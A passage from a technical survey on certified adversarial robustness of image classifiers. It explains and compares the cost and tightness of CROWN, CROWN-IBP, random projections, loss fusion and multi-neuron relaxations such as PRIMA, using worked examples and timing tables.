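CROWN sets α to minimise the area between the ReLU and the lower line. This area is (1 − α)u²/2 to the right of the origin and αl²/2 to the left. The total is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN therefore uses α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. Wong and Kolter instead used α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

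### Substituting backwards through the network

CROWN starts from the margins and rewrites them in terms of earlier and earlier layers. Write zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ for the inputs to the ReLUs of layer k and hₖ for their outputs, with h₀ = x, the image. At each stage, the verifier has a bound of the form

margins ≥ Aₖhₖ + cₖ

The coefficient matrix Aₖ has one row per margin and one column per neuron in layer k. At the start, its rows are the weights of the last layer with the margins folded in. The verifier then repeats two substitutions:

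1. It replaces each hₖ by a line in zₖ. To keep a valid lower bound, it uses the ReLU's lower line where the coefficient in Aₖ is positive and the upper line where the coefficient is negative.
2. It replaces zₖ by Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Together these give Aₖ₋₁ = AₖDₖWₖ, where the diagonal matrix Dₖ holds the slopes of the chosen lines. The slopes depend on the signs of the entries in each row, so each row has its own Dₖ. The intercepts and biases go into the constant c. At the input, each row is a linear function a·x + c, whose minimum over the box around an image x₀ is a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + c.

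A small network shows the difference from intervals. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, let s = x₁ + x₂, and let the output be

y = ReLU(s + 2) − ReLU(s + 1)

The first ReLU's input ranges from 0 to 4 and the second's from −1 to 3. The interval bounds on y are therefore 0 − 3 = −3 and 4 − 0 = 4.

The first ReLU is active and equals s + 2. The second is unstable with l = −1 and u = 3, so its upper line is ¾(s + 1) + ¾. It has a negative coefficient in y, so the lower bound on y uses this upper line:

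y ≥ (s + 2) − ¾(s + 1) − ¾ = ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ½

The minimum over the box is ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. The upper bound on y uses the lower line of the second ReLU. Since 3 is larger than |−1|, CROWN sets α = 1, and

y ≤ (s + 2) − (s + 1) = 1

The linear bounds are therefore 0 and 1, the exact range of y. The inputs x₁ and x₂ enter both ReLUs with the same sign, and the subtraction cancels most or all of their effect. Interval propagation loses this cancellation because it takes absolute values at every layer, whereas backward substitution takes them only once, at the input.

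The choice of α affects the bound even in this example. Wong and Kolter's parallel lines would give an upper bound of 1.75, and α = 0 would give 4, which is no better than the interval bound.

### Why every row takes a forward pass

For a network with L layers of n neurons each, an ordinary forward pass multiplies one vector by L matrices with n² entries each, which takes about Ln² multiplications. Backward substitution multiplies each row of A by the same matrices in reverse order, so one row takes about as long as one forward pass. Bounding K margins therefore takes about LKn² multiplications.

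However, the relaxation lines require l and u for every hidden neuron. Full CROWN also computes these by backward substitution. It bounds the first hidden layer as if it were the output, uses those bounds to bound the second, and so on, so every hidden neuron needs its own row. For layer k, the verifier multiplies n rows through k − 1 earlier layers, which takes (k − 1)n³ multiplications. The total over all layers is on the order of L²n³ multiplications, equivalent to about Ln forward passes.

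With L = 7, n = 10,000 and K = 10, Zhang and colleagues' factor of Ln, which leaves out constants, comes to 70,000 forward passes for each image. Adding up the layers gives 15n³ multiplications, compared with 6n² for a forward pass when the output layer is small, so computing one set of rows is equivalent to 25,000 forward passes. CROWN needs separate rows for the lower and upper bounds of each hidden neuron, because they use different lines, and this doubles the figure to 50,000. Even at this lower figure, an epoch that takes one minute with ordinary training would take about five weeks.

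Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP avoids the rows for hidden neurons. It computes the hidden bounds with intervals, which takes two forward passes, and uses backward substitution only for the margins. The true class needs no row, so with ten classes the backward substitution takes about as much computation as nine forward passes. The method needs only lower bounds on the margins, so there is no second set of rows. The total computation is on the order of LKn².

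In the small network above, CROWN-IBP would compute the same range as full CROWN, because interval bounds are exact for the first hidden layer. In deeper layers, the intervals become wider than full CROWN's bounds, so the relaxation lines lie further apart and the margin bounds are looser.

### The extra difficulty with convolutions

Convolutional layers make full CROWN harder to run efficiently on a GPU. A convolution applies one small set of weights, its kernel, at every position in the image. A layer with 16 input channels, 16 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel has 2,304 weights. If the image has 32 × 32 positions, the layer connects 16,384 neurons to 16,384 others, so the same operation written as an ordinary matrix has about 268 million entries, most of them zero.

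GPU libraries apply the kernel directly and never form this matrix. But full CROWN needs products such as WₖDₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁, where both weight matrices are convolutions. The slopes in D differ from neuron to neuron, so the product doesn't apply the same weights at every position, and a single small kernel cannot represent it. Zhang and colleagues report that existing programs either expanded at least one of the kernels into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both approaches used the GPU poorly.

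CROWN-IBP starts from the last layer, which is small and fully connected. Each row of A then has the same shape as the output of a convolutional layer, so the program can multiply it by Wₖ with a transposed convolution, which GPU libraries provide. Full CROWN could use the same operation, but it would have to process thousands of rows for each image.

### Wong and Kolter's polytope and random projections

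Wong and Kolter trained networks on linear bounds before CROWN-IBP. They enclosed each unstable ReLU in a triangle formed by the upper line and the two arms of the ReLU. The resulting convex set, called the convex adversarial polytope, contains every output the network can produce on the box. Finding the smallest margin in this set means solving a linear program with a variable for every neuron, and training would require solving one for each image and each wrong class at every step.

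Wong and Kolter avoided this by using the dual of the linear program. Every feasible dual solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so there is no need to find the best one. They showed that a feasible solution can be computed in a single pass through a network that closely resembles the one used for backpropagation. Their fixed choice of α makes this pass linear, and the calculation is then nearly the same as CROWN's with parallel lines.

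Computing the hidden bounds still took the most work. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the verifier can use the same coefficients for lower and upper bounds and extend them one layer at a time. Wong and Kolter found that most of the computation came from running one pass for each input value and one for each unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer. Their MNIST network had 784 inputs and 4,804 hidden neurons, so one image needed at most about 5,600 passes, many of them through only part of the network.

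Training the network for 100 epochs took about five hours on one Titan X GPU. Wong and Kolter estimated that this was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. They considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, where the inputs alone would require a pass for every colour value of every pixel.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) uses random projections to reduce the number of passes. The final bound depends on the coefficients only through the sum of their absolute values, ‖a‖₁, and a similar sum over the unstable neurons. The method estimates both sums using random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails.

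If the entries of a random vector r are independent standard Cauchy variables, a·r follows the same distribution scaled by ‖a‖₁. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has a median of 1, so the median of |a·r| over many random vectors estimates ‖a‖₁. The program passes the random vectors through the network's linear operations and never has to compute a.

The sum over unstable neurons includes only positive coefficients. The positive part of a number v is (|v| + v)/2, so the program can estimate this sum from another set of random vectors and one extra vector for the sum without absolute values.

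Most of the experiments used 50 random vectors at each layer. For the seven-layer example, this takes around 150 forward passes in total, compared with 25,000 for the exact calculation with parallel lines. The number of passes does not depend on n, so for a given depth the computation is a fixed multiple of that for ordinary training. The gradient also needs less memory because it passes only through the entries that supply the medians.

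A median can fall below the true sum, which makes the computed margin too high. As with SingleProp, the training loss then no longer gives a guarantee, and the proof has to be done on the finished network. Wong and colleagues could compute the exact bound at that stage because it no longer required storing values for the gradient.

They also described a high-probability bound for networks too large for the exact calculation. A certificate for Wong and Kolter's MNIST network involves 6,572 separate estimates. To be 99% confident that all of them hold, they would repeat each estimate ten times with 200 random vectors and raise the result by about 28%. This takes far more computation than the estimate used in training.

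The savings were large. With ten random vectors, an epoch on the same MNIST network took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti and used under 700 MB of memory. On a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at just over 50,000 hidden neurons, while random projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. Accuracy fell slightly: at ε = 0.1, their small MNIST network had a robust error of 4.99% with 50 random vectors and 4.48% with exact training. (Robust error is the share of test images without a certificate of a correct prediction.)

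Training was still slow on larger networks. A residual network with 107,496 hidden neurons took 1,685 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, or about 28 hours for the usual 60 epochs. On MNIST, a network with 4,804 hidden neurons took 74 seconds per epoch, and one with 82,536 took 2,174 seconds, which is 29 times as long for 17 times as many neurons. The larger network was also deeper, and each additional layer requires its own random vectors.

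### How long CROWN-IBP takes in practice

Zhang and colleagues timed IBP, CROWN-IBP and the convex adversarial polytope with 50 random projections on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives total training times in seconds for six of their networks, identified by the number of filters in each convolutional layer.

| Dataset and filters | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Polytope with projections | CROWN-IBP ÷ IBP | Polytope ÷ IBP |
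|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4, 8 | 245 | 371 | 1,708 | 1.5 | 7 |
| MNIST: 16, 16, 32, 32 | 364 | 954 | 35,518 | 2.6 | 98 |
| MNIST: 64, 128, 128 | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 | 3.5 | 156 |
| CIFAR-10: 8, 16 | 734 | 1,148 | 2,372 | 1.6 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10: 8, 8, 16, 16 | 1,048 | 1,859 | 18,691 | 1.8 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10: 32, 32, 64, 64 | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 | 2.9 | 36 |

Zhang and colleagues reduced the polytope method's batch size where necessary to fit the GPU's memory, which puts it at a small disadvantage here. This can explain only a little of the difference in time, because on the widest MNIST network the polytope method took almost two days and IBP took 17 minutes.

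Zhang and colleagues also trained DM-large, the largest network from Gowal and colleagues' experiments, on four GPUs. CROWN-IBP took 1.5 times as long as IBP on MNIST and 2.3 times as long on CIFAR-10, where the run lasted about 25 hours. They report no training time for the polytope method on this network.

The CROWN-IBP paper reports that CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP across all the networks tested, and gives a theoretical maximum of ten times. That maximum is too high as a comparison with IBP, because it is based on IBP taking only one forward pass. IBP takes two, and CROWN-IBP takes the same two plus nine for the margins, so the ratio is 11 to 2, or 5.5.

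In most settings, CROWN-IBP shifts gradually from linear to interval bounds during the warm-up and uses only interval bounds once ε reaches its target. In the standard schedule for the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the first 10 of 200 epochs are ordinary training and ε rises over the next 120. Averaging the pass counts over such a run lowers the expected ratio to just under 4.

The remaining difference probably comes from how well each method uses the GPU. Small networks leave much of a GPU idle, so the nine rows can run in parallel like a larger batch. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation. It fits the timings because, among the networks they trained on one GPU, the widest on each dataset had the highest ratio.

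These measurements all use ten classes. With 200 classes, CROWN-IBP would need 199 rows, and by the same count the ratio to IBP during the warm-up would rise from 5.5 to about 100. Loss fusion removes this dependence on the number of classes, K.

### Forward mode and truncated substitution

A verifier can also compute linear bounds from the input to the output, which *Automatic Perturbation Analysis* calls forward mode. For every neuron, the verifier stores a lower and an upper linear function of the input, and it computes each layer's functions from those of the previous layer. The coefficients for a layer form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input value.

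With n₀ input values, each layer multiplies an n × n weight matrix by an n × n₀ coefficient matrix. Over L layers, this takes on the order of Ln₀n² operations, equivalent to n₀ forward passes. The number of outputs hardly affects this total. The same pass also bounds the hidden neurons, so the computation does not have to restart at every layer.

Forward mode is a poor choice for bounding the margins of an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and only ten classes, so CROWN-IBP's nine rows require far less work. Forward mode is preferable when the input is small and there are many outputs, as in a control program that reads a few sensors. It also suits problems where only a few inputs can change, since fixed inputs need no columns. Even for images, it can be much faster than full CROWN when a verifier computes linear bounds on every hidden neuron.

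In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) developed Relaxed-CROWN-v, a compromise between full CROWN and forward mode. By the time full CROWN reaches a later layer, it has already expressed the bounds of each earlier neuron as linear functions of the input. Relaxed-CROWN-v can therefore stop substituting backward after at most v layers and insert these stored functions.

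With v = 1, each layer uses only the stored functions of the previous one. Lyu and colleagues call this case linear bound propagation (LBP) and note that it is similar to forward mode. Each further layer of substitution adds a product of two n × n matrices. Ignoring constant factors as before, the costs for the seven-layer example with CIFAR-10 inputs are:

| Computation | Multiplications | Forward passes |
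|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | Ln² | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP, backward substitution | LKn² | 9 |
| LBP or forward mode | Ln₀n² | 3,000 |
| Relaxed-CROWN-2 | L(n + n₀)n² | 13,000 |
| Full CROWN | L²n³ | 70,000 |

For a fixed v, the computation grows linearly with the number of layers, whereas full CROWN's grows quadratically. The result is less tight because, where the substitution stops, the verifier has to use the stored lower function for some neurons and the stored upper function for others, and errors in the two no longer cancel.

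Lyu and colleagues measured verification times for an ordinarily trained MNIST network on a Titan X. Per image, IBP took 0.006 seconds, CROWN-IBP 0.011, LBP 0.027 and full CROWN 0.25. LBP was about nine times as fast as full CROWN and took 4.5 times as long as IBP. Based on the number of passes, LBP would be hundreds of times slower than IBP, so the pass count greatly overestimates the difference on a network this small.

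They also introduced CROWN-LBP, which uses LBP for the hidden layers and a full backward substitution for the outputs. It took 0.032 seconds per image. They proved that its bounds are at least as tight as those of LBP and CROWN-IBP, and no tighter than those of full CROWN. IBP's bounds are no tighter than those of any of the other methods. The proof requires the lower line of every unstable ReLU to be flat (α = 0).

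This condition matters for networks trained on interval bounds. With α = 1, the lower line falls to l at the left end of the range, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. IBP uses 0 as the lower bound there, so CROWN's usual rule can give worse bounds than IBP. Zhang and colleagues found this on an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where IBP gave a verified error of 10.68% and CROWN gave 65.26%.

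Lyu and colleagues compared CROWN's usual rule for choosing lower lines with flat lower lines on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a DM-large network they had trained with IBP. At ε = 8/255, IBP failed to certify 70.10% of the images. LBP failed on all of them with CROWN's usual rule and on 70.05% with flat lines. CROWN-LBP with flat lines failed on 69.98%. The extra computation therefore improved on IBP by at most 0.12 percentage points on this network.

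They attribute the small gain to inactive neurons. In an ordinarily trained network, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable, and LBP and CROWN bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP bounds. In the IBP-trained network, most neurons were inactive, and linear and interval bounds treat inactive neurons the same way.

The gain was larger when Lyu and colleagues trained DM-large with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-LBP reduced the verified error of an IBP-trained network from 52.02% to 47.26% at ε = 2/255, but only from 69.05% to 68.45% at 8/255.

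Lyu and colleagues trained networks with IBP and CROWN-IBP, and used LBP and CROWN-LBP only to verify the trained networks. Full CROWN was impractical for DM-large even for verification, because it needed more than the GPU's 12 GB of memory for a single image and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

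## Loss fusion: bounding one loss instead of every class

CROWN-IBP carries one row of coefficients backwards for every wrong class, although training needs only one number, the loss. Loss fusion, which Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, bounds the loss with one row of coefficients.

### One row for the whole sum

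In terms of the margins mᵢ, the cross-entropy loss is

L = log S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)

Xu and colleagues treat S as the output of the network, so the exponentials and the sum become extra layers on top of the scores. The verifier looks for an upper bound S̄ on S over the whole box. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, log S̄ is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The calculation has four steps:

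1. IBP passes the box through the network and gives a range for each negated margin, lᵢ ≤ −mᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
2. The exponential curves upwards, so between lᵢ and uᵢ it lies below the straight line that joins its two end points. The verifier replaces each exponential with this line, which has slope sᵢ = (exp(uᵢ) − exp(lᵢ))/(uᵢ − lᵢ).
3. Adding up the lines gives S ≤ c − Σ sᵢmᵢ, where c collects the constants.
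4. The margins are linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer, so −Σ sᵢmᵢ is a single row of coefficients for that layer. CROWN's backward substitution carries this row to the input, where the verifier takes the maximum over the box.

Suppose a three-class problem has one input x between −1 and 1, and the two margins are 2 + x and 2 − x. Each margin has a minimum of 1, so separate bounds give a loss of log(1 + 2e⁻¹), or about 0.55, even though one minimum occurs at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. With fusion, both negated margins range from −3 to −1, so the lines that bound their exponentials from above have the same slope, and x cancels when the verifier adds them. This gives S̄ = 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³ and a loss bound of about 0.35. The true loss equals this bound at both ends of the range.

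Each row takes about as long as one ordinary pass through the network. If that pass takes time r, K rows take O(Kr) time and one row takes O(r), the same order as IBP. The number of classes still affects the last layer, where the verifier needs a range and a slope for every class, but this layer grows with K in ordinary training too.

The interval bounds take two forward passes and the fused row takes about one more, so loss fusion takes about three in total. Bounding each margin separately takes 11 passes with ten classes, 201 on TinyImageNet and 1,001 on ImageNet.

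Xu and colleagues implemented loss fusion in auto_LiRPA, their open-source library for computing bounds on PyTorch models. Most earlier programs handled only simple feed-forward or residual networks, and researchers had to derive the bounds by hand for each new architecture. auto_LiRPA represents a model as a graph of operations and has a bounding rule for each type of operation, so the exponentials and the sum in the loss can be included as additional operations. Its backward pass starts at the output and processes an operation only after all the later operations that use its result. In networks with shortcut connections, coefficients reach the same layer along several paths, and this order lets the program add them up before going further back.

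### When the fused bound is tighter

Xu and colleagues also give a theorem on tightness. Let bᵢ be the lower bound on the margin against class i. If the fused calculation uses the same margin bounds to draw its lines, so that uᵢ = −bᵢ, the theorem gives

worst loss in the box ≤ log S̄ ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ))

The first inequality holds because S̄ is an upper bound on S. The second holds because the usual formula on the right amounts to replacing each exponential with the constant exp(uᵢ), its highest value in the range. The sloping line lies below this constant except at uᵢ, where the two meet. All the exponentials have positive weight in the sum, so the lower lines give a smaller upper bound on S.

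In the main text, Xu and colleagues twice describe the quantity inside the logarithm as a lower bound on S. This must be a slip, because a lower bound would not guarantee anything about the worst case. In the example above, 1 + 2e⁻² is a lower bound on S, but its logarithm is 0.24, below the true worst loss of 0.35. Their proof in the appendix uses the upper bound.

The proof also assumes that backward substitution never loosens the margin bounds it starts from. CROWN's usual choice of lower line can violate this assumption. Suppose the only margin is ReLU(z), where z ranges from −1 to 2. The interval lower bound on the margin is 0, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. CROWN's rule picks the lower line with slope 1, which falls to −1 at z = −1, and the fused loss is 0.89. A flat lower line gives 0.69 again. Xu and colleagues mention in their appendix that flat lines are suitable for training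 with fusion.

In practice, the two calculations start from different margin bounds, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. CROWN-IBP computes each bᵢ by backward substitution, but the fused version has to choose its lines before the backward pass, so it uses the wider ranges from IBP. The theorem therefore only guarantees that the fused loss is no higher than the loss from interval bounds, even with flat lower lines. The fused loss can still be higher than the loss from separate linear bounds.

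The small two-ReLU network from the section on linear bounds is an example. Its output y ranges from −3 to 4 according to IBP and from 0 to 1 according to CROWN. If y is the margin in a two-class problem, the three losses are:

| Calculation | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | log(1 + e³) = 3.05 |
| Fused linear bound | log 12.49 = 2.52 |
| Separate linear bound | log 2 = 0.69 |

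The separate linear bound is exact here, while the fused bound is much closer to the interval result. With only two classes, fusion cannot improve on a separate linear bound that is at least as tight as IBP's, because there are no other margins to cancel against. With more classes, cancellation can tighten the bound more than the looser lines weaken it, as in the three-class example. Xu and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of fused and unfused training on the same network, so their experiments do not show which effect is stronger in practice.

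### Measured training times

Xu and colleagues timed four types of network on four GTX 1080 Ti GPUs, with batches of 256 images on CIFAR-10 and 100 on TinyImageNet. The table gives the seconds per epoch, with ratios recalculated from these times. (For IBP on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the paper gives 2.55 times ordinary training, but the times give 2.25.)

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | Linear, separate margins | Linear, fused | Fused ÷ ordinary | Fused ÷ IBP |
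|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: CNN7 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 56.1 | 33.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet | 22.1 | 54.4 | out of memory | 90.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet | 19.4 | 43.7 | out of memory | 74.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNeXt | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| TinyImageNet: CNN7 | 56.7 | 112.1 | out of memory | 163.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| TinyImageNet: DenseNet | 135.2 | 318.8 | out of memory | 514.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
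| TinyImageNet: WideResNet | 133.1 | 407.7 | out of memory | 635.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| TinyImageNet: ResNeXt | 92.6 | 191.3 | out of memory | 337.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The ratio of training time with fused bounds to ordinary training time hardly depends on the number of classes. For CNN7, it was 2.8 with ten classes and 2.9 with 200. For WideResNet, it rose from 3.9 to 4.8, probably more because of the network than the number of classes, since the TinyImageNet version was two and a half times as wide relative to the standard design. Based on the pass count, fused bounds should take 1.5 times as long as IBP, and the measured ratios are between 1.5 and 1.8.

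Based on the number of passes, bounding the margins separately with ten classes should take 3.7 times as long as bounding the fused loss. The measured ratios were only 1.7 for CNN7 and 2.4 for ResNeXt. As with CROWN-IBP's earlier timings, this is probably because a GPU can process several rows in parallel when the network is small.

When each method used the largest batch that fit in memory, ordinary training sped up the most, so training with fused bounds took between 3.7 and 9.4 times as long as ordinary training.

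On TinyImageNet, this second set of timings includes CNN7 and ResNeXt with separate margins, although only 12 images fitted in a batch. An epoch with CNN7 took 4,344 seconds with separate margins and 98 seconds with fusion, a factor of 44. For ResNeXt, the factor was 47. Both factors are consistent with the speed-up of about 50 times that auto_LiRPA's *Examples* gives for datasets with many classes. At the CNN7 speeds, the 400-epoch warm-up that Xu and colleagues used on this dataset would take about 20 days with separate margins and 11 hours with fusion. Part of the gain comes from fusion's lower memory use, which allows larger batches.

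Fusion also made it possible to train a WideResNet on downscaled ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, using linear bounds on the same four GPUs.

Later, Mao and colleagues estimated that a fused CROWN-IBP step takes 4T, twice their figure for IBP. They describe the step as an interval pass plus backward substitution but do not say how much of the 4T each part takes. The pass count above gives 3T if the gradient computation grows in the same proportion, and Xu and colleagues' measurements for CNN7 are slightly below that. In Mao and colleagues' runs, fused CROWN-IBP took 1.9 to 3.0 times as long as IBP, with the highest ratio on TinyImageNet. The 4T estimate is therefore reasonable for their implementation but somewhat high for the original one.

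Over a whole training run, the slowdown relative to IBP can be smaller than these ratios. Xu and colleagues switched gradually from linear to interval bounds during the warm-up, as in the original CROWN-IBP schedule. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up took 800 of the 2,000 epochs. With their times for CNN7, the whole run would take about 1.2 times as long as the same schedule with IBP throughout.

### What fusion leaves unchanged

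Fusion only reduces the work of the final backward pass. The ranges of the hidden neurons still come from IBP and are as loose as before. If full CROWN or forward mode computed these ranges instead, computing them would take most of the time, and reducing the final pass from K rows to one would save little.

Certifying a test image still requires separate margins, because a provably safe prediction can have a high loss when there are many classes. A verifier that uses linear bounds therefore needs one row per wrong class again. This is much more manageable than in training, because the calculation runs only once per test image and requires no gradient.

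Fusion remains the usual choice in recent implementations of CROWN-IBP. Mao and colleagues use the name CROWN-IBP for the fused version by default, because the original cannot scale to TinyImageNet. CTRAIN, a training library that includes the tuning procedure of Kaulen and colleagues, builds its methods on auto_LiRPA. Its *CROWN IBP* wrapper uses fusion by default, combining the network and its cross-entropy loss into one model before computing bounds. The lower-level training function has fusion off by default, although its description gives the opposite setting, so anyone who calls it directly has to switch fusion on.

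That training function also does a small amount of extra computation. The fused model returns S rather than the class scores, so the program runs another forward pass, without gradients, to count how many training images the network classifies correctly.

Fusion matters less for the methods that now give the best results. According to Kaulen and colleagues, these methods rely on interval bounds, and SABR and MTL-IBP perform best at different trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Neither computes a row of coefficients for each class, so fusion would not save any computation or memory.

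## Multi-neuron relaxations and whether tighter bounds repay their cost

Intervals, linear bounds and fused linear bounds all relax one neuron at a time. A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several neurons jointly, which gives tighter bounds but takes far more computation. So far only verifiers use it. Computing time explains much of this, but training with tighter bounds also often produces worse networks, even when there is enough time to compute the bounds.

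### What relaxing each neuron separately loses

Let a and b each range from −1 to 1, and let a layer compute x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. Two ReLUs turn these into y₁ and y₂, and the next layer adds them. Both x₁ and x₂ range from −2 to 2, so interval bounds allow a sum of up to 4. The upper line for each ReLU is y ≤ ½x + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 2 = a + 2

which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. At a = 1 and b = 0, both ReLUs receive an input of 1, and each line allows an output of 1.5 instead of 1.

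The lines leave this room because each ReLU's input could be anywhere from −2 to 2. But the two inputs depend on each other: |x₁| + |x₂| never exceeds 2, so when one is 2 the other must be 0. A constraint on both neurons can use this fact:

y₁ + y₂ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1

The left side is convex in a and b and the right side is linear, so checking the four corners of the square is enough. The two sides are equal at all four. The new bound, a + 1, is at most 2 and therefore exact.

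Choosing better lines would not have helped, because the tightest convex set around a single ReLU, the triangle that Wong and Kolter used, still allows a sum of 3. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave this limit its usual name, the convex relaxation barrier. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) note in *PRIMA* that the error can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

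*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) tightens the relaxation while still treating one ReLU at a time. It relates each ReLU's output to all the values that feed into it, instead of only to their weighted sum.

### Groups, joint hulls and the growth of constraints

The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer is the convex hull of all its possible pairs of inputs and outputs. Computing this hull takes time exponential in the number of neurons. In 2019, Singh and colleagues proposed a compromise called k-ReLU, which computes exact hulls for small groups of k neurons and combines the constraints from all the groups. PRIMA follows the same plan with a faster, approximate hull computation. For each layer, it works as follows:

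1. It divides the neurons into sets and picks groups of k neurons from each set, with a limit on how many neurons two groups may share.
2. For each group, it bounds every sum of the inputs in which each input has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1.
3. It computes a convex set that contains all combinations of inputs and outputs for the group.
4. It adds the constraints that describe this set to those of the other groups.

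Step 2 produces 3ᵏ − 1 constraints, leaving out the case where all coefficients are zero. For the pair in the example, these are the eight upper and lower bounds on x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and they describe the set of possible inputs exactly. In larger networks, they only approximate that set.

Step 3 takes the most work. The signs of the inputs divide the set into up to 2ᵏ pieces, and every ReLU is linear within each piece. The hull of all the pieces has 2k dimensions, one for each input and output. The table shows how quickly these numbers grow with k.

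| Group size k | Input constraints | Sign patterns | Dimensions of the hull | Possible groups among 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 | 75,287,520 |

PRIMA adds the output dimensions one at a time instead of working in all 2k dimensions from the start. In the example, it would split the possible inputs into four pieces and add only y₂ to each. It would then merge the pieces in pairs in three dimensions, add y₁, and merge the remaining two shapes in four dimensions. The merging algorithm is exact in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, it may return a set that contains the hull but is slightly larger, which keeps the bounds valid, and it runs in polynomial instead of exponential time.

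For a single group of four ReLUs, the standard hull computation takes several minutes, while PRIMA's takes less than 50 milliseconds. For groups of three, Müller and colleagues found that PRIMA's was 200 times faster on average on a small MNIST network. The approximate sets were only a few percent larger by volume than the exact hulls and needed only a quarter as many constraints, which also made the next stage faster. They were about a third of the size of the sets that single-neuron constraints allow.

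Despite the speed-up, Müller and colleagues used groups of three neurons in all their experiments. They found that many small groups worked better than a few large ones. On the small MNIST network, one image required about 400 groups.

### Solving the relaxed problem

Once it has all the constraints, the verifier must find the smallest value of each margin that the constraints allow. PRIMA treats this as a linear program, with variables for the neurons and constraints for the linear layers, the individual ReLUs and the groups. For fully connected networks, it also solves additional optimisation problems to narrow the ranges of individual neurons. The solver runs on a CPU, and Müller and colleagues identify it as the main bottleneck now that computing the hulls takes little time.

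MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), uses PRIMA's constraints but solves the dual problem on a GPU. The example shows how this works. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, the joint constraint implies

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (1 − γ)(y₁ + y₂) + γ(½(x₁ + x₂) + 1)

The verifier can now replace the remaining y₁ and y₂ with their usual lines and substitute backwards, as CROWN does. For γ between 0 and 1, the bound is 3 − γ. When γ exceeds 1, the coefficients of y₁ and y₂ become negative, so the verifier has to use the lower lines, and the bound becomes 2γ. The bound is tightest at γ = 1, where it equals 2.

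Any multipliers γ ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them by gradient steps and stop at any time. But each step requires computing a backward substitution and its gradient, and each joint constraint adds a multiplier.

### Seconds per image, and an estimate for training

Müller and colleagues ran k-ReLU and PRIMA on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The table gives the average time per image in seconds and the number of images verified.

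| Network and training method | Neurons | k-ReLU, seconds | PRIMA, seconds | k-ReLU, verified | PRIMA, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100, ordinary | 510 | 307 | 159 | 441 | 510 |
| MNIST 8 × 100, ordinary | 810 | 171 | 301 | 369 | 428 |
| MNIST 5 × 200, ordinary | 1,010 | 187 | 224 | 574 | 690 |
| MNIST 8 × 200, ordinary | 1,610 | 464 | 395 | 506 | 624 |
| MNIST ConvBig, certified | 34,688 | 40 | 11 | 736 | 775 |
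| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, adversarial | 4,852 | 86 | 13 | 399 | 446 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, adversarial | 62,464 | 346 | 176 | 459 | 483 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, certified | 107,496 | 91 | 64 | 245 | 249 |

On the first network, PRIMA verified about 51% of the images, while linear bounds alone verified about 16%. On all six networks with published results, the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues verified fewer images than PRIMA, and it took between 102 and 3,451 seconds per image.

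Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA directly with linear bounds by bounding the steering angle predicted by a driving network with 107,032 neurons. At ε = 1/255, PRIMA took 130 seconds per image, while a GPU program for linear bounds took 1.55 seconds.

No one has measured how long training with these methods would take, but the times per image allow a rough estimate. The fastest case, 11 seconds per image on MNIST, would take about a week per epoch for the 60,000 training images, or a year and a half for the 70 epochs that CTBENCH used. At 176 seconds per image, one epoch on CIFAR-10 would take over 100 days, and 160 epochs would take about 45 years. IBP trained the larger CNN7 for 160 epochs in a little over three hours.

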